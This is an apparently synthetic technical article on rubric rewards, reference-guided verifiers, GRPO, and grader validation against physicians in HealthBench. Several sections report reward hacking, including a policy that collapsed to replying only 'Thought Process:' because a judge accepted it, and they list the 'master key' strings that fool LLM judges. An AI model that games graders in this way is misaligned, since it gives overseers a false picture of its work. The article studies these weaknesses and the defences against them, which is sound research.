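# Rubric-based graders and reference-guided verification for tasks without automatic checks

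## Rewards for answers that no program can check

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model late in training, after it has learned from a large body of text and from example answers. The model being trained, or policy, samples answers to prompts. Each answer is called a rollout and receives a score, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

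For several years the score came mostly from a reward model, a second neural network that learned from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The policy was then trained to raise the predicted score. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can handle almost any kind of text, but the reward model returns a single number with no reason for it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer more cheaply.

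### Checks that a program can run

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its training set had 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school word problems, 7,500 competition problems, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a short program can test, such as a minimum length. For a word problem, the program extracts the final number from the rollout and compares it with the known answer. The reward is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training objective subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's.

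The gains were fairly modest. In the version with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems. In the 70-billion version, accuracy on word problems stayed at 93.5%.

The same recipe fits any domain with an automatic check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic algebra, unit tests for code, proof checkers, database lookups and the result of a game. It claims that only one failure remains, an answer that passes the check without being right, such as code that exploits a weak test. *Tulu 3* suggests two more. On competition problems, looking for the answer in three formats instead of one sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points, so the stricter program had been marking right answers wrong. And when the drift penalty was loosened, average scores across all the benchmarks generally fell as the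 policy moved away from its starting point, although the check itself worked correctly.

### A question with no answer key

When someone who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe, good replies can differ widely. One might say that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding and that paracetamol is usually the better choice. Another might ask which blood thinner it is, explain the danger at more length and send the person to a pharmacist. Exact matching against either reply would fail the other. A test suite doesn't work because there is nothing to execute, and the closest substitute, a search for the word "bleeding", would also pass a reply that denies any risk of bleeding. A pass/fail check also gives no partial credit, so a reply that leaves something out gets the same zero as one that could put the person in hospital.

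A research report is even harder to check automatically. It may run to thousands of words, two good reports on one subject can rest on different sources, and checking whether a citation supports its sentence requires reading the source. Short texts can be hard to check too. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains models to write feedback on student essays, rejects a single binary rule as too coarse for judging feedback, and human preferences as subjective and open to exploitation. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call the problem a "verification gap".

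### Reference answers, rubrics and judges

Developers fill the gap in two main ways, and both need a judge, a language model that does the grading.

Developers can give the judge a reference answer, a solution they take as correct. The judge receives it with the question and the rollout, and decides whether the two solutions agree. Some developers train a model, called a trained verifier, specifically for this job. Comparison works well for questions with one result that can be phrased in many ways, such as a physical quantity or the name of a compound. It works less well for the ibuprofen question, because an excellent reply can differ from the reference in what it covers.

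A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading an answer, each with a weight. The term comes from educational testing. Chen and colleagues say the criteria should be explicit, organised, separable and open to independent checking. They also distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment: a holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic one scores several dimensions, and an atomic one breaks quality into statements that the judge marks yes or no. Training has tended to use atomic rubrics because yes/no verdicts are easy to add up.

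A reference answer can also help in writing the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a language model the question and a reference answer and tells it to write criteria and label each one essential, important, optional or "pitfall" (a common mistake). The instructions describe the reference as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive.

A small rubric for the ibuprofen question could look like this:

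| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding risk | +5 |
| Names a safer painkiller | +3 |
| States a false dose | −4 |

The last line is a penalty item. It describes a fault, so a "met" verdict on it is bad news for the rollout.

In the usual set-up, which *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) writes out formally, the judge sees the prompt, the rollout and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false. A rule then turns the verdicts into one reward. This rule is the aggregation, and the basic version is explicit arithmetic (the alternative, implicit aggregation, leaves the judge to settle on one overall score):

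$$r = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of all met criteria}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

A common last step clips the result to the range 0 to 1. In the ibuprofen example, the denominator is 5 + 3 = 8. A reply that only warns of bleeding scores 5/8, or 0.625, and one that also names a safer painkiller scores 1. Other schemes normalise penalties differently, but this one leaves them out of the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores 1 however many penalties the rubric lists.

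The weights encode judgments that are easy to miss. A reply that meets both positive criteria but also states a false dose gets (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5, while a reply that only names a safer painkiller gets 0.375. With a penalty of −4, the rubric therefore ranks a thorough answer with a dangerous error above a thin answer without one, which may not have been intended.

### From scores to updates

Most of the training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt it goes through the same steps:

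1. Sample a group of rollouts from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.
5. Update the policy, using the result (the "advantage") as the strength and direction of the push on every token of that rollout.

Steps 3 and 4 in symbols, for rollout *i* in a group with rewards *r*:

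$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update also limits how much credit one step can earn for changing a token's probability, and it includes a KL penalty like the one described above. Here is a group of four replies to the ibuprofen question:

| Rollout | Criteria met | Sum of weights | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bleeding risk, safer painkiller | 8 | 1.000 | +1.37 |
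| B | bleeding risk | 5 | 0.625 | +0.34 |
| C | safer painkiller | 3 | 0.375 | −0.34 |
| D | safer painkiller, false dose | −1 | 0.000 | −1.37 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.364. The update makes A much more likely, B slightly more likely, and D much less likely. If the reward were pass/fail and only a perfect answer passed, A would get a normalized reward of +1.73 and the other three would get −0.58 each, so the update would not favor B over D. Distinguishing between imperfect answers is the main practical reason to give partial credit.

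Because only differences within the group count, a judge that scores every rollout too high by the same amount does no harm, as long as no score is clipped. If it scores some rollouts too high and others too low, the policy moves towards whatever distinguishes the overrated ones. Clipping can also hide differences in quality. Rollout D's raw score was −0.125, and a reply containing only the false dose would have scored −0.5, but both are clipped to 0, the same score as an empty reply. In a group where every rollout is clipped to 0, GRPO gives the policy no signal to remove the false dose.

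### From written principles to laboratory practice

Researchers used written criteria in rewards before anyone called them rubrics in this sense. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wrote about ten principles, had a model pick the better of two answers according to a principle, and trained a preference model on those picks to supply the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) came closer to the present form. In it, a model judged yes/no propositions about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology, and a weighted sum of the resulting probabilities went directly into the reward.

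Mu and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on the grader. With the same propositions, and on replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, their smallest grader averaged 44% accuracy and their largest averaged 94%.

Among large laboratories, DeepSeek, in China, has given the clearest first-hand account of how it rewards answers that no program can check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, with voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. Voting over six judgments raised the model's average on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, from 87.0 to 89.6. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still uses rule-based checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, it dropped the conventional reward model, prepared "rubric-guided RL data", and made the policy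 itself the judge, using reinforcement learning to train both its judging and its answering.

DeepSeek, the developer, describes the resulting scoring as highly robust and says it needs only a small set of human annotations. One weakness is that a judge with the same weights as the policy probably shares its factual errors, such as a wrong drug dose.

### When the score rises and the answers do not improve

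Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. The ibuprofen rubric allows this in two ways. The judge can make a mistake, such as giving 5 points to a reply that mentions a small bleeding risk and then tells the person to go ahead. The rubric can also omit something important, even if the judge applies it perfectly. A reply that warns of bleeding, recommends paracetamol and then advises the person to stop taking the blood thinner meets both positive criteria, incurs no penalty and scores 1. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rubrics from people or from a simple prompt often miss the points that take specialist knowledge, and those are often the ones that matter most.

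*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect score. It is the standard experiment on the subject and predates rubric rewards. Because human labels were too expensive, the experiment treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. Policies then trained against the smaller models. The small model's score is called the proxy, and the large model's score is called the gold.

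The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues could fit the gold score under reinforcement learning with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The formula returns to zero at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out, and there the whole gain has gone, if the fit holds that far. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. A policy of 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL distance as one of 1.2 billion, which Gao and colleagues had not expected. A stronger KL penalty acted much like stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stretch where more proxy reward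 means strictly less true reward, and notes that other researchers found the same inverted U in methods that use no reward model at all.

In rubric training, the proxy score comes from the judge used in training, and the gold score comes from a stronger judge that is not used in training. Gao and colleagues' gold model defined the true score by construction, but a stronger judge is only a better reference. If it uses the same rubric, it will also fail to penalize the advice to stop the blood thinner.

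*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) follows the typical practice of using one model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge answers for the reward and another, GPT-4.1, to judge the trained policy's answers on separate benchmarks. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may well share some mistakes. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run whose results are hard to interpret. Its developers trained on part of a set of 402 instruction-following prompts, with an average of 7.44 yes/no criteria each, and paid about $12 for the judging over 50 training steps. The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. They generated new answers with the best checkpoint and the starting model, and used a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade them. The result also suggested an improvement, but they call it inconclusive because the answers and the judge had both changed.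 Grading one fixed set of answers with both judges would have separated the two effects.

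## Trained verifiers that compare an answer with a reference solution

A checker that works by fixed rules can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written differently from the reference, and the update then pushes the policy away from a correct solution. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples. For a physics question, the reference was "4.9 J" and the policy answered "4.9 N·m", which is the same quantity because a joule is a newton-metre. For a line in space, the reference was "x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t", and the policy left out the letters x, y and z. For a question about vapour pressure, the reference was "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the policy gave the same two values in a sentence, with 26.32 for the second.

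Their rule-based checker rejected all three, although it used Math-Verify, an open-source library that parses mathematical expressions and tolerates more variation than a plain string match. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct, the checker accepted only 22.2%. Lists and short phrases caused the most trouble. The checker could reject even a correct multiple-choice answer if the policy wrote out the option's text instead of its letter.

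Answers of this kind are common outside the standard mathematics benchmarks. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 60.3% of mathematics exam questions, and 45.4% of questions across a wider range of subjects, have a single-term numerical answer that rules can check. The references in their school mathematics data averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level, compared with one word in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems.

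Long rollouts are also difficult to check because they contain many intermediate results, and the checker has to find the final answer before comparing it with the reference. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several rule-based checkers on human-labelled answers. Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time on mathematics but only 65.9% on the full mixture of mathematics, multiple choice, short answers and classification.

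### How developers train a verifier

A trained verifier reads the question, the reference answer and some or all of the rollout. Training it requires many correctly labeled rollouts. Developers rarely pay people to label them all, so the labels usually come from a larger model.

Su and colleagues, at Tencent and Soochow University, collected their verifier's training data from a reinforcement learning run. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its rollouts. The run used 40,000 prompts with four rollouts each, giving 160,000 verdicts, and the researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. Because the policy was changing as it trained, its rollouts varied in quality and formatting, as they would when the verifier came into use. The verifier reads only the last line of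 the rollout.

To check the labels, they measured the 72-billion-parameter model's agreement with GPT-4o using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 in the other subjects. These figures are for the model that made the labels, and the small verifier could have done worse.

The verifier in *General-Reasoner* is smaller, at 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a short answer extracted from the rollout, writes out its reasoning and ends with true or false. Its training data came from the same pipeline that built the questions, in which Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote eight candidate solutions per question and also supplied the verdicts. Of the 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the verifier accepted 78.7% and the rule-based checker 22.2%. This test only detects wrong rejections, so a verifier that always returned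 "true" would have scored 100%.

*xVerify* used the most human labour. Its developers drew their training data from 191,600 answers that 19 language models gave on 24 question sets. GPT-4o labelled each training answer twice, with different prompts, and people then checked the harder mathematics and every case where the labels differed. People checked every label in the test data. The developers also rewrote answers into equivalent forms, for instance by changing option letters to Roman numerals or adding three to five equivalent versions of a formula. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples.

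They trained 14 verifiers of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which read the entire rollout. On the test set, the smallest was right 96.9% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter version 97.5%, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o. On a second test set, drawn from seven question sets that the verifiers had not trained on, the smallest scored 95.5% and GPT-4o 96.2%. So a very small model can do nearly as well as a large general one on this task, at least on ordinary answers. The smallest verifier's accuracy dropped to 91.9% on mathematics in unfamiliar formats.

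Chen, Yu and colleagues designed *xVerify* to score finished models. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a family of verifiers that can score finished models or supply the reward in training, along with VerifierBench, a benchmark for testing verifiers.

### Turning the verdict into a reward

The simplest reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Su and colleagues also tried a soft reward, based on the probability *p* that the verifier assigned to its own verdict:

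$$r = \begin{cases} p(\text{yes}) & \text{if the verdict is yes} \\ 1 - p(\text{no}) & \text{if the verdict is no} \end{cases}$$

With a soft reward, a rollout gets 0.3 instead of 0 if the verifier returns "no" with a probability of 0.7. Under REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, replacing the binary reward with the soft one raised accuracy on the multi-subject questions from 27.3% to 31.2%. Under a variant called REINFORCE++, the two rewards gave nearly the same accuracy, 29.1% and 29.0%, and in mathematics they differed little under any algorithm, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

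Ma and colleagues used a plain verdict with two adjustments. A rollout with no recognisable final answer got −0.5. An accepted answer got 1, minus 0.05 for each unit by which its length differed from the reference's, up to 0.5. The deduction discourages padding, but a correct answer in a different form can lose up to half its reward, which brings back a little of the sensitivity to form that the verifier was meant to remove.

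Both groups compared their verifier with rule matching as the reward, with everything else held the same. Su and colleagues found the larger gains:

| Training questions | Mathematics, rules | Mathematics, verifier | Multi-subject, rules | Multi-subject, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

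The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly. With the verifier, accuracy kept rising as data increased. With the rule-based reward, accuracy on the multi-subject questions fell almost to the untrained model's 15.0%, perhaps because the rule rewarded any answer that contained the reference string and the policy had more time to exploit that.

The gains were much smaller in *General-Reasoner*. After 120 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 60.1% with the verifier and 58.1% with rules on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the scores were 30.5% and 30.1%.

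Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the scoring. Su and colleagues graded the test answers with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had also labelled the verifier's training data. If the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could have accepted them for the same reasons. The risk is greater because that model turned out to be very easy to fool.

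### Answers with nothing in them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comparing each rollout with a reference answer. Rollouts shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply even though the reward penalized it.

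The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.3% of cases its whole reply was "Thought Process:". Nearly all the others were variations on "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct, so the reward alone made training look very successful.

To find out how widespread the flaw was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten strings that contain no answer, so any "yes" from a verifier would be a false positive. They call these strings "master keys". Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the answer to every question in five test sets, three of mathematics and two of general questions, about 18,000 questions in all.

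The table shows these false-positive rates averaged over all strings and test sets, along with the highest rate for any one string on any one set. The kappa column gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers. Five of the researchers voted on the correct verdict for each answer.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Average false positives | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
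| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Verifier of Ma and colleagues, 1.5B | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | – | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Verifier of Su and colleagues, 7B | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Retrained verifier, 7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it still accepted most of the empty answers. The agreement test didn't detect this because it used normal attempts at the questions rather than blank spaces. Reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing, and it reinforces whatever scores well, however odd. Agreement with experts on typical answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

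The highest rate probably matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one string that works. The verifier from *General-Reasoner* accepted "Solution" less than 1% of the time on every set, but it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

### Why large judges fall for it

Larger Qwen2.5 judges did not consistently have lower false-positive rates. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, but its kappa with people was only 0.10, so it was nearly useless as a judge. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

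Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves, compare their own result with the reference, and return "yes" because those two agree, largely ignoring the rollout. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the rollout and the reference. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a set of competition problems. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, so the explanation is incomplete. Removing the question is also risky outside mathematics, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

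Having the judge reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five such verdicts had inconsistent effects. It cut the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Voting helps when errors are random, but the judge's errors here are not random.

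Blocking the ten strings wouldn't be enough either. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the strings they already had. One result, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions.

### Retraining on truncated solutions

More training data was the defence that worked. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Su and colleagues' set and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, typically a statement of what the solution was about to do, and labelled each one "no". They added these to the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned two verifiers, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training data contained none of the ten test strings.

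The average false-positive rate was 0.1% for the smaller verifier and 0.8% for the larger one. The effect carried over from opening sentences to punctuation marks. Accuracy on normal answers hardly changed, with a kappa of 0.90 for the smaller verifier and 0.91 for the one Su and colleagues trained without the extra examples.

But that earlier verifier was already fairly robust. Its average rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though its labels came from a model that accepted two thirds of the empty answers. This is probably because few of the 160,000 rollouts were empty, so the larger model's weakness rarely affected the labels. The prompts may also have contributed, because each specialised verifier used its own. The extra examples had their clearest effect on the highest rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

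The test used fixed strings, so it can't show what a policy would find over a long training run against the new verifier. Zhao and colleagues note that they did not cover phrases at the end of a solution, such as those that announce a self-check. Wrong answers that look right are a separate problem. On VerifyBench-Hard, a public benchmark of difficult comparisons with human labels, the 32-billion-parameter verifier was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 88.8% for o1 and 84.3% for GPT-4o.

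All the judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not hold for later models. The test takes few resources to repeat on any judge before training starts.

### What a reference answer cannot do

Even a perfect verifier can only check whether an answer agrees with the reference, so it may reject a correct answer when a question has more than one. Su and colleagues built their multi-subject data from 638,000 multiple-choice questions by removing the wrong options. Without its options, a question like "Which of these is a noble gas?" can be correctly answered with neon, argon or krypton, but the reference lists only one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 22.6% of their multi-subject test questions correctly. Su and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, but some of the questions may have lost the information that made the answer unique.

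A wrong reference does more damage, because developers usually instruct verifiers to trust it. The prompt for Omni-Judge, a verifier for mathematics, includes "The reference answer is ALWAYS correct", and the one for *General-Reasoner* forbids the verifier from solving the question. If three rollouts in a group of four are right and the fourth makes the same mistake as the reference, GRPO with such a verifier makes the wrong rollout more likely and the three right ones less likely.

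Ma and colleagues used a filter that should catch some of these cases. They dropped a question as probably faulty if all eight of Gemini's solutions disagreed with the reference, and as too easy if all eight agreed with it. The filter can't distinguish a bad reference from a very hard question, and a bad reference survives if even one of the eight solutions makes the same mistake. The final set had about 230,000 questions, and *General-Reasoner* does not estimate how many still have a wrong reference.

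Long answers are a third problem. The school mathematics questions often have several parts, and a single verdict gives no credit for getting three of four parts right. The soft reward doesn't fix this, because it measures the verifier's confidence in its verdict, and a verifier can be confident that an answer is incomplete. Verifiers that read only the last line or an extracted answer also miss errors in the earlier reasoning. The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues calls a correct result from a flawed derivation "spurious reasoning".

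A rubric written from the reference, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, restores partial credit, but the judge may still be unable to determine whether a specific claim in the rollout is true.

### Giving the judge a document that the policy cannot see

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory address the judge's lack of knowledge in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They started from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents held by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. For each training example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used a passage from one document to write a question and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy sees only the question, while the judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, sees the question, the rollout, the rubric and the passage.

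Because the policy doesn't see the passage, it can't earn points by copying from it. It has to produce the content from knowledge already stored in its parameters, and the judge checks the result against the passage. The same setup would work with a patient's chart or a code repository instead of a passage.

The judge scores each criterion anywhere from zero to its full weight, rather than giving a yes or no. All the weights are zero or positive, so the rubric has no penalty items. An invented detail reduces the total only if it lowers the score on some criterion, so the policy may learn to guess confidently.

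Bhattarai and colleagues also give a reason to prefer many criteria to one overall score. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and equally large, with variance τ², then the variance of the error in the reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\text{sum of the weights})^2}{\text{sum of the squared weights}}$$

With ten equally weighted criteria, the effective number of criteria is 10 and the variance falls to a tenth. With two criteria weighted 5 and 3, the effective number is 64/34, or about 1.9. The formula doesn't cover errors that go in the same direction on every criterion, as when an empty opening phrase misleads the judge on all of them.

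They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, with GRPO, using 64 prompts per step and 32 rollouts per prompt. Each step required 2,048 calls to the judge, which took up most of the running time. On held-out questions, the starting model earned 26.1% of the available points, a version fine-tuned on questions and answers from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the GRPO version earned 71.7%, close to GPT-OSS-120B's score.

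GPT-OSS-20B supplied the training reward and also scored this test, so the result could partly reflect a policy that has learned to write answers this judge scores highly. It is surprising that an 8-billion-parameter model came near a 120-billion-parameter one on specialist questions without seeing the documents, and a second judge would have helped to show whether the answers were really that good.

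Accuracy rose less on outside benchmarks, where no judge was involved, from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% on the competition problems. It rose most on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 25.2% to 33.9%. GPQA questions have four options, so the starting model did no better than guessing, and some of the gain may come from handling the format better.

Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the judge agrees with people, that they made only one training run, and that their results can't rule out reward hacking. They list four safeguards: a low sampling temperature for the judge, a zero reward when its output is malformed, the source passage, and validation on held-out questions with the same judge. None of these would show whether the judge gives points to an answer with no content.

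## HealthBench and the checking of a grader against physicians

Bhattarai and colleagues trained against a judge without measuring how well it agreed with people. OpenAI included that measurement in HealthBench, its May 2025 set of medical conversations for testing language models. HealthBench scores finished models, but its rubrics have the same form as those used in training. Later benchmarks in medicine, law and finance have copied its scoring and its way of checking the grader.

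### From a conversation to a score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. *Dissecting HealthBench*, an analysis of their content, counts 4,248 in English, 192 in Spanish, 173 in Portuguese and 387 in 29 other languages. Only 1,030 mention the patient's age, so a good reply may have to ask for it.

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. They wrote 48,562 criteria in total, nearly ten per conversation. A set of 34 "consensus" criteria, which physicians agreed on, applies to many conversations. These cover topics such as emergency referrals, asking for missing context and expressing uncertainty.

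Here is an invented case in the same form. A parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A physician reads the message and writes four criteria, and the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides for each one whether a reply meets it:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a doctor must see the baby today | +10 | met | not met |
| Asks whether the baby is feeding normally | +5 | not met | met |
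| Explains how to take the temperature properly | +3 | met | met |
| Suggests waiting a day or two | −9 | not met | met |

Reply A gets 13 of 18 possible points, or 0.722. Reply B gets (5 + 3 − 9)/18, or −0.056. HealthBench keeps the negative score and clips only the average over all conversations to the range 0 to 1. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, also leaves the scores of single cases unclipped. The two replies average 0.333. Clipping each reply's score separately, as developers often do with rewards in training, would raise the average to 0.361, because the bad advice in reply B would no longer count in full.

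### What the physicians and the grader judged

The score is only as reliable as GPT-4.1's verdicts, so OpenAI compared them with physicians' verdicts on the same material. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes and reanalyses the data from that comparison, in which 186 of the 262 physicians took part. In each case, a physician read a conversation and a reply and marked one of the 34 consensus criteria as met or not met. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict. Overall, 77.0% of the verdicts were "met", and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

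The comparison treats the physician's verdict as the target and the grader's verdict as the prediction, as described in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that follows the same protocol. To compare two physicians, *JHealthBench-L* uses each one's verdicts as the target in turn.

The simplest summary would be the share of verdicts on which grader and physician agree. HealthBench uses macro-F1 instead. For each verdict *c* ("met" or "not met"), TP counts the cases where both return *c*, FP the cases where only the grader does, and FN the cases where only the physician does. Then

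$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

Suppose a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met. One judge returns "met" every time without reading anything. Another reads the replies, but wrongly rejects 10 of the 80 met criteria and correctly rejects only 10 of the 20 unmet ones.

| Judge | Agreement | F1 on "met" | F1 on "not met" | Macro-F1 |
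|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 80% | 0.889 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Reads the replies | 80% | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.688 |

Both judges agree with the physician 80% of the time, but only the second ever identifies a fault. The same problem arises in HealthBench's own cases. A judge that always returned "met" would match 77.0% of the physicians' verdicts, about as often as two physicians match each other (about 77.5%), but its macro-F1 would be about 0.435.

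In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the imbalance ran the other way, with unmet criteria outnumbering met ones, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have scored well on raw agreement.

### How good 0.709 is

GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. The physicians' macro-F1 with each other ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes, so GPT-4.1 is towards the upper end, although its score is an overall figure and theirs are for separate themes. GPT-4.1 also scores slightly above a rough estimate of physician agreement. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases and each marks 77% as met, the macro-F1 between them is about 0.68.

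The choice of physicians made little difference. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explains 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the physicians were about equally strict, and removing the votes of the seven least typical ones lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

GPT-4.1 seems to agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but this is a fairly modest claim. The judge that scores 0.688 in the table above misses half of the unmet criteria, and half of its "not met" verdicts are wrong. A judge in this range is useful when its grades are averaged over 5,000 conversations, but errors of that size are much more of a problem in training, where every rollout gets a reward.

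The figure also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 grades tens of thousands of others, which physicians wrote for individual conversations. These criteria may be easier to judge because they are more specific, or harder because no group of physicians had agreed on their wording.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas tested most of the obvious explanations for why physicians split on more than a fifth of cases, and nearly all of them failed. The criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in whether a case passes, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree about it. Medical specialty made almost no difference. A model given numerical representations of the full text predicted disagreement no better than chance.

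Missing information was one of the few factors that affected how often physicians disagreed. They split on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased something ambiguously. On conversations that were complete but medically uncertain, they split on 13.4%, about the same as the 13.2% on conversations with no uncertainty. Physicians apparently have more trouble agreeing when they must guess what the user meant than when medicine hasn't settled the question. Clearer, more complete conversations would therefore remove only a little of the disagreement, because this factor accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

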